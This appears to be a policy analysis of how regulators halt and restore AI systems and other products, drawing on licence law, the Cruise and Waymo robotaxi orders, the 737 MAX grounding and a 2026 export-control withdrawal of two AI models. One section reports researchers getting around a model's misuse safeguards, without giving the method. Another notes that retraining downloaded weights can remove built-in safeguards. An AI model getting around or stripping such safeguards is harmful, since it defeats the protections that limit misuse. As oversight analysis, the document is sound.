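Section 558(c) of the US Administrative Procedure Act, as published by the National Archives, requires an agency to give the holder of a federal licence notice and a chance to comply before suspending or revoking it. An agency that wants only a temporary halt must therefore follow the same steps, with the same exceptions, as one that wants to revoke the licence. The holder can respond to the notice by showing that it was complying all along or by fixing the problem.

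Agencies fill in the details. For example, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) rule *§ 555.71 Opportunity for compliance* gives a licence holder 15 days to respond. An official who wants to skip this step has to allege in the notice that there was wilfulness or that there is an overriding public interest.

The renewal rule, which FindLaw's *5 U.S.C. § 558* gives in full, can keep a licence in force well past its expiry date. Suppose a federal agency licensed the triage tool until 31 December 2028. If the vendor filed a complete renewal application in October 2028 and the agency took 14 months to decide, the licence would run until December 2029, almost a year past its date, and a longer backlog would extend it further. The agency could not avoid this by issuing a "new" licence each time, because the rule also covers applications for new licences. Anyone who wanted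 the tool removed sooner would have to persuade the agency to suspend or revoke the licence, and the notice requirement would then apply.

The expiry date still gives the agency some advantage. As worded, the notice requirement covers the withdrawal, suspension, revocation or annulment of a licence, but not refusal to renew one. The vendor therefore has to make the case for renewal, even if it can keep operating while the agency considers it. An agency can give up this advantage, as ATF does by offering the same chance to comply before it denies a renewal.

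An agency can also use its own rules to limit how often licences continue past their expiry date, because a licence continues only if the renewal application is "timely and sufficient" under those rules. The agency could require applications six months before expiry and treat any application without a fresh evaluation of the tool as insufficient. A vendor that had collected no evidence could not rely on the agency's delay to keep its licence.

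Federal agencies don't need a licence to run AI systems themselves, so section 558(c) does not protect those systems. OMB's memo on federal AI use requires agencies to safely discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet the minimum safeguards. Certified pilots are exempt from those safeguards, so failing to meet them would not force a pilot to end, though the agency can choose to stop it at any time.

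### Seven binding provisions in forty instruments

Laws written specifically for AI contain much less about stopping. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding provision that lets a public authority order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires that systems be built so they can be halted. None fully specifies when operation may resume.

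The proportion depends partly on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the 40 entries are US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make it seven out of 28. Other entries, such as the OECD's principles and the AI companies' own policies, have no legal force, so they could not contain a binding requirement. Perez also left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as driving, so the survey does not include California's return conditions. These choices are less likely to explain the lack of return terms, since all seven binding instruments lack them too.

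Vietnam's AI law comes closest to a complete set of powers to stop AI systems. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and authorities can also order a suspension or recall. Systems that were already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, authorities can still seek to suspend or end the operation of any such system that poses a risk of serious harm.

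South Korean law lets the head of every central government agency order an emergency shutdown, but sets up no dedicated body to do so. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a problem or the circumstances are serious. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require providers to plan for closing a service and to warn users beforehand.

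No US law in the survey lets an authority halt a running AI system. The closest is California's AI Transparency Act, which requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Perez found only one other proposal that considered the downsides of a shutdown.

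### The grounding of the 737 MAX

Aviation law sets out more fully how a product that has been stopped can return to use. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned the aircraft from flying with immediate effect, though planes already in the air could finish their journeys. The FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. Perez points out that it was still the last of the world's main aviation regulators to ground the aircraft. China had done so two days earlier.

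The ban lasted 20 months. The problem lay in flight-control software and its interaction with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so a return required new software, new training and a fresh regulatory review. When the FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, it issued a directive listing the work each aircraft needed before it could fly again, so planes could return one at a time as airlines completed the work. The return depended on proof that the airline had removed the risk, not on a date set in advance or the end of the accident investigations.

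A similar order for the triage tool would name the faulty version and require the vendor to correct the scores for older patients with infections. Each hospital would then test the new version on its own records and retrain its staff before switching the tool back on. Such orders are easier to enforce in aviation, because regulators approve an aircraft's design before it enters service and know where every plane is. Few authorities have a comparable register of AI systems.

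A stop order may also need to specify the condition the system is left in. Perez describes the 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope overnight. After a fire in the locomotive, firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed, which also cut the supply to the air brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Emergency orders then set out how railways must secure a stopped train. For a triage tool, the equivalent would be a rule for handling patients already in the queue when the tool is shut off.

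### The drilling moratorium and its limits

Courts can overturn a stop that covers too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Hornbeck Offshore Services challenged it, and the district court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The court criticised the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

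The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that finding in 2013 because the injunction applied only to the first moratorium. Perez reads the injunction as leaving the power to impose moratoria intact. According to one legal scholar, the episode led to the loss of roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and cut deepwater permits by about 71%. Some of the damage outlasted the moratorium because rigs had left the Gulf.

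The FAA's ban on the 737 MAX was also a blanket stop, but every plane it covered had the same design, so a fault in two of them was good evidence about the rest. Drilling rigs have different equipment and crews. AI systems can resemble either. If 50 hospitals run the same version of a triage tool, a fault at one is a reason to stop it at all of them. Stopping every triage tool on the market because one vendor's product failed would be more like the drilling moratorium, and a regulator would need evidence that the products share the weakness, for example because they use the same underlying model.

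### Fast stops and protection for operators

Operators have good reasons to want notice, clear grounds and a hearing. A regulator can suspend a company by mistake, and the company may never recover the customers it loses. Vague grounds such as "unreasonable risk" also leave companies unsure how to comply, which deters investment. Notice protects users as well, because a hospital with 30 days' warning can arrange for nurses to take over.

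The case for fast powers is that people can be hurt during those 30 days. Regulators are also likely to delay even without a notice period. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash, in October 2018, but did not, and the second crash killed 157 people. A regulator that hesitates when it has emergency powers will probably hesitate longer if it must first give notice and wait for a reply.

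The triage example shows how strong the evidence should be before an authority halts a system during an investigation. Suppose the investigation lasts one period, in which a good tool yields 10 and a bad one does 20 of harm, and that stopping costs 5. If p is the probability that the tool is bad, a halt is worthwhile when

20p > 10(1 − p) + 5

which means that p must be above 50%. Now suppose the authority instead restricts the tool to younger patients, at a cost of 1. If this prevents 18 of the 20 harm from a bad tool and gives up only 3 of the 10 benefit from a good one, the restriction is worthwhile when

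18p > 3(1 − p) + 1

or when p is above about 19%. The figures are invented, but a well-aimed restriction can justify action on much weaker evidence than a full halt would need. An authority that can only suspend or revoke has to let a 30% suspicion go.

California's new rules combine the two approaches fairly well. The DMV can restrict or suspend a permit immediately if a hazard is imminent, and the operator gets a hearing within three weeks of asking for one. The rules are weaker after the hearing, because an operator that has fixed the problem can submit its evidence and then wait indefinitely for the DMV to decide whether it is satisfied. A deadline for that decision would protect operators without slowing the initial stop.

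## Robotaxi permits in California

California has acted against two robotaxi companies, first under its old permit powers and then under its new ones. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. In November 2026, it barred driverless cars run by Waymo, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, from freeways but left Waymo's permits in force. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides whether driverless services may charge fares, had expanded each company's service shortly before the DMV acted.

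### Cruise, August to October 2023

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a paid service in San Francisco around the clock. Within days, according to the California State Assembly paper, its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. In response, the DMV negotiated a fleet cut that limited Cruise to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, half its previous number.

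The DMV had little information about such problems. Its rules required companies to report crashes during testing, but not once they had a deployment permit. The agency learned about stranded cars from social media and the news.

At about 9.30 pm on 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour before stopping again. The California DMV (2023) found in its order on the driverless-testing permit that this second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

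Officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise the next day. According to the order, the footage they saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video at the meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that staff had tried to play it all, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The firm also found that nobody had described the dragging aloud. Even by this account, the officials could have left the meeting without knowing about the dragging.

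On 24 October, eleven days after receiving the full footage, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. For each permit, one ground concerns the cars and the other concerns the company's honesty or conduct.

| Permit | Ground about the cars | Ground about the company |
|---|---|---|
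| Deployment | The vehicles were not safe for the public's operation | Cruise had misrepresented safety information |
| Driverless testing | The safety of people on the road required an immediate suspension | An act or omission by Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk |

The car in the crash was operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV reasoned that Cruise's test cars might treat an injured pedestrian the same way. The department also considered Cruise's silence at the meeting a danger in itself, because it made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

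The Assembly paper calls this a revocation, but both DMV documents describe a suspension. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, and the DMV would reinstate the suspended permits once the company showed it had corrected the deficiencies. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but the order would stay in force while it waited.

### How far the suspension ended Cruise

Two days after the order, Cruise stopped its driverless service in every other city, although California's DMV had no authority there. Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California. In December 2024, nearly 14 months after the suspension, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. GM kept the technology for Super Cruise, the driver-assistance system in its ordinary cars.

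The suspension probably contributed to this. It stopped Cruise's driverless service in its home city for an unknown period, while Waymo kept operating there. Cruise still had engineers to pay, and GM had to decide whether to keep spending on a business that might never get its permits back.

But the DMV's order covered only California, and during 2024 Cruise put cars with safety drivers back on the road in Arizona and Texas. If the California permit had been the main obstacle, GM could have relaunched the driverless service in those states. GM's stated reasons for giving up would also have applied to a company with all its permits. The crash and Cruise's handling of it would have damaged the company's standing with regulators and riders whatever the DMV did. The order looks like one cause among several, and GM might well have given up without it.

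Pony.ai, the only other company that the DMV had acted against by June 2026, got its permit back. The DMV stopped its driverless testing after one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators traced the crash to small rounding errors that shut down the driving system, and Pony.ai corrected the code. By late 2022, the DMV had let the company test again with a safety driver. It then suspended that permission over the company's test drivers and restored it at the end of the year. Pony.ai later moved its operations out of California. A suspended company could therefore regain its permit in practice, but neither company runs a robotaxi service in the state today.

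### Waymo's freeway service, November 2025 to November 2026

Waymo opened freeway routes in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025, first to riders who had signed up to try new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that nine days later the DMV expanded Waymo's permitted driving area to the entire Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California.

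Waymo's trouble with roadworks began in Phoenix. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, describes six incidents in April 2026 in which the company's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) quotes a passenger who wrote of feeling "utterly helpless" as the car "blasted through cones".

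Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Customers could still get rides that avoided highways, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). On 8 June, the company's safety board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The recall was unusually easy because Waymo owned every car and could fix them all with new software. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed any car that detected it might be in one.

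Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June. Public freeway rides returned in late July, beginning in Phoenix (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). On 14 August, the CPUC (2026) approved a filing Waymo first made in January. The approval let Waymo expand its service across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and bring it to Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026).

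On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. The DMV's freeway restriction took effect on 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that it covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, the same two types the DMV had suspended for Cruise.

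Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets that same day, a spokesperson told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). This included Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. The company kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. Its street service also continued, with more than half a million trips a week by Waymo's count (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026).

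The restriction appears to be still in force. The pause was continuing on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) described it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, and by early December no report had surfaced that the DMV had lifted its order.

### Full suspension and partial restriction compared

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | At most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night in San Francisco | 3,871 freeway-capable cars across the US at the June recall |
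| Riders' alternatives | Taxis, ride-hailing, Waymo | Waymo on slower streets, taxis, ride-hailing |
| What the order stopped | All driverless operation on California's public roads | Driverless operation on California's freeways |
| Main evidence | A crash in which the car dragged a pedestrian | Repeated entries into roadworks and an attempt to pass police |
| Source of the evidence | Largely video that Cruise held | Police encounters, public video and Waymo's recall report |
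| Condition for return | Show that it has corrected the deficiencies | Show that its corrections are effective |
| Deadline for the DMV to decide | None | None |

Each order was roughly as broad as the fault it addressed. A car that can't detect a person underneath it is dangerous on any street, so barring Cruise from certain types of road would not have helped. Waymo's cars had failed on freeways, which are easy to separate from the rest of the network. If the DMV had been able to restrict Cruise's permits in 2023, it could have required a human in every car. But that would also have ended the driverless service, and the suspension already allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver.

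The regulator's trust in the company probably mattered as much as the type of road. A partial restriction is safe only if the regulator has good reason to believe that the fault is confined to the operations it has stopped. After the October meeting, the DMV could not rely on Cruise for that evidence, and it would have had to rely on Cruise's reports to check that the company was keeping to any tighter limits. Waymo, by contrast, had described the spring incidents in a federal filing, and the police had dealt with one of the November incidents. If Waymo had hidden the incidents in Phoenix, a narrow order would have been much harder to defend.

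Waymo's gradual expansion also made a narrow order practical. Its service had run without public freeway rides until November 2025, so the restriction returned it to something close to an arrangement that had already worked. Waymo still had the software to route trips over surface streets and had used it during the summer. Some trips take longer, and a few may no longer be worthwhile, but riders can still get a car. A hospital that introduced its triage tool for every patient at once would have no earlier stage of partial use to return to, so it would have to rely on nurses to do triage without the tool.

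Both companies withdrew more service than California required. A company's cars run the same software in every state, so a fault that appears near San Francisco may also appear in Phoenix, and a crash there while the California case was open would be hard to explain. California's power to stop a service therefore affected other states, but only because the companies chose to withdraw service there too. Under different management, Waymo might have kept its freeway rides in Texas.

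The narrower order also attracted less attention at first. The DMV announced Cruise's suspension on the day it happened. Waymo's restriction became public six days after it took effect, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it. Riders notice when a whole service is suspended, but they have little reason to attribute a slower route to a regulator.

### Whether narrower powers make it easier to act

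A regulator that can order a small restriction might act sooner than one that can only close a company down. California's record broadly fits this. The state first allowed driverless cars in April 2018, and by June 2026 the DMV had acted against only Pony.ai and Cruise. It then restricted Waymo's permits about six months after adopting the new rules.

It is less clear how the DMV's speed in the two cases compares. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the first November incident and suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash, but the 22 days include the time it spent getting the full video. If the count starts with the first known problems in California, the DMV took almost six months to restrict Waymo and about ten weeks to suspend Cruise.

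It is also unclear whether the DMV used its new power in May. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the November incidents had occurred "despite a prior restriction", which might refer to an earlier official order. However, Waymo told Quartz (2026) that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily, and the Assembly paper, written in June, mentions no action against the company. The earlier restriction was probably Waymo's own. If so, the DMV left the matter to the company the first time and acted only when the repair failed.

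Groveman called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". An immediate suspension on safety grounds would have had to meet the same test, so the narrower order required no less evidence. But a mistaken freeway ban does less damage than a mistaken suspension, which plausibly makes officials more willing to sign the narrower order, though no official has said so about this one.

Without the new power, the DMV would probably have tried persuasion again, as it had in 2023, when Cruise agreed to halve its fleet. Waymo had also left the freeways once voluntarily, so the rides might have stopped on the same day without a formal restriction. But the restriction means that the DMV has to be satisfied before they restart, at least in California. In June, Waymo had decided for itself that its repair was good enough to return.

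### Whether a large operator is harder to stop

Waymo's size would give any regulator a reason to hesitate before suspending it. When the DMV suspended Cruise, Waymo was still operating. By June 2026, Waymo was the only company running a commercial driverless service in California, so a full suspension would have left riders with no other robotaxi.

Stopping the service entirely could also lead to deaths, if Waymo's safety figures are right. The company says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. If so, moving its passengers into human-driven cars would make injury crashes on those trips five to six times as frequent. The figure comes from Waymo and covers its driving as a whole, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are around road workers. It is still a good reason to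 stop only the freeway driving and let the street service continue.

However, the DMV was reluctant to use its full power even when the operator was small. In August 2023, Cruise had at most a few hundred cars on San Francisco's streets, yet the DMV negotiated a cut to Cruise's fleet rather than impose a suspension. It changed its approach after a person was severely injured and Cruise gave an incomplete account of the incident. Waymo says its November incident in the roadworks involved no injuries or collisions, and nobody has accused the company of concealing anything.

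A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 is a closer test of whether an operator's size affects how the DMV responds. Traffic signals went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the road. A freeway ban would not have helped on city streets, and the DMV could still only suspend or revoke permits. The DMV took no permit action, and Waymo later updated its software. Waymo's size might explain the DMV's restraint, but so might the lack of a narrower power or the fact that the cars eventually completed their trips.

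Two cases are not enough to separate these explanations, because the law, the fault, the company's candour and the size of the fleet all differed between them. If the DMV suspended a large operator that had withheld evidence of a serious injury, or one whose cars were dangerous on every street, size would look much less important. The two cases do show that the state can halt a small driverless service completely, and can remove one part of a much larger service while the rest keeps running.

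### The evidence Waymo needs to return

The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. This requirement is broader than Waymo's June update, which was meant to improve how the cars respond to emergency vehicles when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. On Interstate 280, by contrast, the police were slowing ordinary traffic. A broader requirement makes sense after the narrow fix failed, but "other hazards" has no obvious limit, and the DMV has not said publicly how much evidence would be enough.

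Freeway tests with a person at the wheel can supply some of the evidence that a software fix works. Suppose that, without a further fix, a Waymo car would wrongly enter one in every 1,000 freeway construction zones it approaches. The company installs new software, and its test cars pass 1,000 zones without an error. That result would have a 37% chance of happening even if the software had changed nothing. Waymo would need about 3,000 clean passes to bring the chance below 5%. The real error rate may be quite different, but the rarer the error, the more testing Waymo needs to show that it has been fixed.

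The errors also cluster. Seven cars made the same mistake in the Bay Area on one day in May, so 3,000 passes through a few sites would be weaker evidence than 3,000 independent trials. The testers would need to vary the layouts, the signs and the time of day, and to count every time the person at the wheel had to intervene.

Waymo evidently thought its summer repair was good enough, but its cars were back in a construction zone about 14 weeks after public freeway rides resumed. If the DMV accepts the same kind of evidence this time, the order may add little except delay. The DMV could specify in advance how many clean passes Waymo needs and how varied they must be. That would give Waymo a clear target and make it harder for either side to settle for less when riders ask for their freeway routes back.

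## AI models withdrawn after release

Waymo could take all its cars off the freeways in a day because it owned the cars and ran their software. A company decides how much of that control to keep over an AI model before releasing it.

### Hosted models and published weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can withdraw the model by refusing those requests. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

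Nobody can recall published weights, because a downloaded copy works without contact with the developer. The developer can delete its download page, but it doesn't know who has a copy and can't disable those copies. Other firms may also be selling access. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, a post by the coding-tools company Kilo, lists three firms that offer MiniMax M3, a Chinese model with published weights. If MiniMax withdrew M3, those firms could keep offering it, and any customer with a copy could keep using it.

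An authority could still order large hosting firms to stop offering a withdrawn model, which would matter for models too big for ordinary hardware. Safeguards are harder to preserve. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already run, but they work only if the model's operator cooperates. Someone who retrains a downloaded copy can remove the safeguards inside it, though controls on the surrounding platform may survive.

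A developer can postpone the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights by hosting the model for some months first. It then learns about faults while it can still act on them, which is the advantage Arrow and Fisher saw in leaving land undeveloped. However, researchers and companies that need their own copy have to wait.

If the triage vendor builds its tool on a hosted model, the hospital can also lose the tool because of a dispute between the model's developer and a government. A model downloaded to the hospital's own servers would keep working. Downloaded models are a dependable fallback for customers for the same reason that regulators cannot recall them. Digital Today reports that companies took a new interest in such models after the events of June 2026.

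### Preparing a hosted model for rollback

To roll back a hosted model, the developer needs the earlier weights, the instructions and filters that ran with them, and enough computing capacity for everyone who will move back. Companies regularly retire old versions because they occupy hardware that could run newer ones.

A staged rollout limits the damage before any rollback is needed. If a developer has 10 million users and starts with 1%, a fault reaches at most 100,000 people, and everyone else still has the old version. This helps only if the developer measures whatever is going wrong.

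Access controls let a developer stop part of a service, but they depend on information the developer already has. The developer usually knows which organisation pays for an account and roughly where a request comes from, but rarely the user's nationality.

A fallback has to survive whatever stopped the main system. An older model from the same company covers a fault in the new one, but it doesn't cover a bankruptcy or an order against the whole company. A second supplier covers more, provided the customer has tested its work on that supplier's models, because instructions written for one model can give worse results on another.

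### Actions that outlast the model

Many models now work as agents, which use software tools to edit files, send messages or change databases. Withdrawing a model prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. For example, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes how the payments company Stripe used Claude Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day. Fable 5 went offline soon after its release, but that did not change the code it had written. If the code had contained a fault, Stripe's engineers would have had to find and repair it separately.

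*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the agent must be able to restore that state without help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change.

An ordinary activity log rarely meets all three. It may record that an agent changed a file without keeping the file's earlier contents. Even with a complete log, an organisation can't take back information that has left it. If a triage agent emails a patient's details to the wrong doctor, the hospital can delete its copy, but the doctor may have read the email.

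Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes. The lowest class, for tools that only read information, has 333. The other 203 include 115 in the least reversible class and only 31 in the class for tools whose effects can be undone exactly. These labels are cautious drafts, because a tool's default class reflects its broadest effect. But when Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, 67 of 148 ratings were stricter than the draft and only six were more lenient.

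Restoring an old state can also destroy other people's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both changes. A merge that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the latest version kept the other writer's paragraph, but it could not resolve overlapping edits. The longer an agent runs, the more later work depends on what it did, so even a perfect log becomes less useful.

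Stopping an agent halfway through a task may leave a database half converted or an order placed but not paid for. Perez adds that several companies can each control part of an agent system, so stopping it at one point may leave it running elsewhere. Before withdrawing the model behind an agent, an operator therefore needs to know which other programs the agent has started.

### Recall by remote update

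Some makers can change a product remotely after selling it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, over Autosteer, a feature that helps keep a car in its lane. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had found that the system might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla kept the feature but added warnings and controls through a remote software update, so owners didn't have to visit a workshop.

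US law treats Tesla's remote update as a recall because the manufacturer has to remedy a safety defect, wherever the car is. In practice, it was closer to a restriction than a withdrawal. A remote update can reach many products quickly, but proving that it works is harder than delivering it. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the remedy after further crashes involving updated cars. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

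### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Both models were offline three days later. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that the government called at 1 pm the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. A written order arrived at 5.21 pm, and users lost access by about 10 pm.

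The order was an export-control letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from accessing either model without a licence, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the department had previously said remote use of software was not an export.

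Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

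Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said other public models had the same level of capability. The company argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

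Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. If so, the withdrawal did little to keep those abilities from anyone. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. But officials had reason to worry about more than the specific finding, because only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, and a small failure in them could have been a warning of a larger one. The government never published an assessment that made this case, and the tests of other models came from Anthropic, which wanted the withdrawal reversed.

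Access returned first for users Anthropic could identify. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. A developer that had verified its customers' nationalities in advance might have kept much of Fable 5's service running too, though its customers would have given up some privacy.

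The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often, sending them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Customers had no published return conditions, so they couldn't plan around a likely date.

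### Customers during the 19 days

Axios reported that when access ended, developers found automated work frozen partway through and companies hurried to switch to rival models. Many had the easier option of switching to another Claude model. The same day, GitHub suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot coding assistant, which offers models from several companies, but kept Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models (GitHub, 2026).

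Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and recorded which model they named in their pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). Before the suspension, they named Fable 5 in 82.3% of pull requests. During the suspension, they named it in 0.9% and Opus 4.8 in 74.6%. In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, they named it in 26.9%.

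Use of Fable 5 would probably have fallen even without the withdrawal, because the study selected people who had tried the model in its launch days, when curiosity was highest. When Fable 5 returned, it also sent some routine coding work to Opus 4.8, and subscribers soon had to pay extra to use Fable 5. Some developers may have found the older model good enough, since the pace of their work hardly changed. The data can't separate these explanations from each other or from lasting damage caused by the withdrawal, and only about 1% of the merged requests made with Anthropic's coding tool name a model in their description.

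Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, provides further partial evidence. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, argues that Anthropic lost customers because of the ban. It reports that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while the share of GLM, a Chinese model family, rose from zero to 6.7%.

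However, a new GLM model came out on 16 June and would have taken some traffic even without the ban. DeepSeek and Google also lost share, although nobody had withdrawn their models. The post's figures imply that Anthropic handled more traffic at the end of June than in the week before Fable 5 was released, about 5.6 trillion units of text against 4.6 trillion. The ban may have slowed Anthropic's growth, but the evidence for a mass departure is weak.

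*Total Recall*, by the consultancy Forrester, argues that most companies had not had time to build Fable 5 into their products, so the harm was probably limited. It warns that the next suspension may come later in a model's life. Collingridge's dilemma implies that withdrawal would then harm customers much more.

Security teams may have been worse off. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that organisations were using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did. More than a hundred technology executives asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders. Their complaint is compatible with Anthropic's claim that other models could match Amazon's findings, since those findings involved fairly simple flaws. But it implies that the withdrawn models had abilities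 the alternatives lacked, which was also why the government worried about them.

The order changed how some executives in Europe saw their suppliers. Marc Warner, the chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, said in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) that almost nobody had taken the idea of a US cut-off seriously before, and that European companies had no ready alternative. Forrester doubts that buying from another country solves the problem, because a European or Chinese supplier is also subject to its own government.

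One customer, the US company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The return of access solved the company's immediate problem but left the legality of the order undecided.

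### GPT-4o withdrawn, restored and retired

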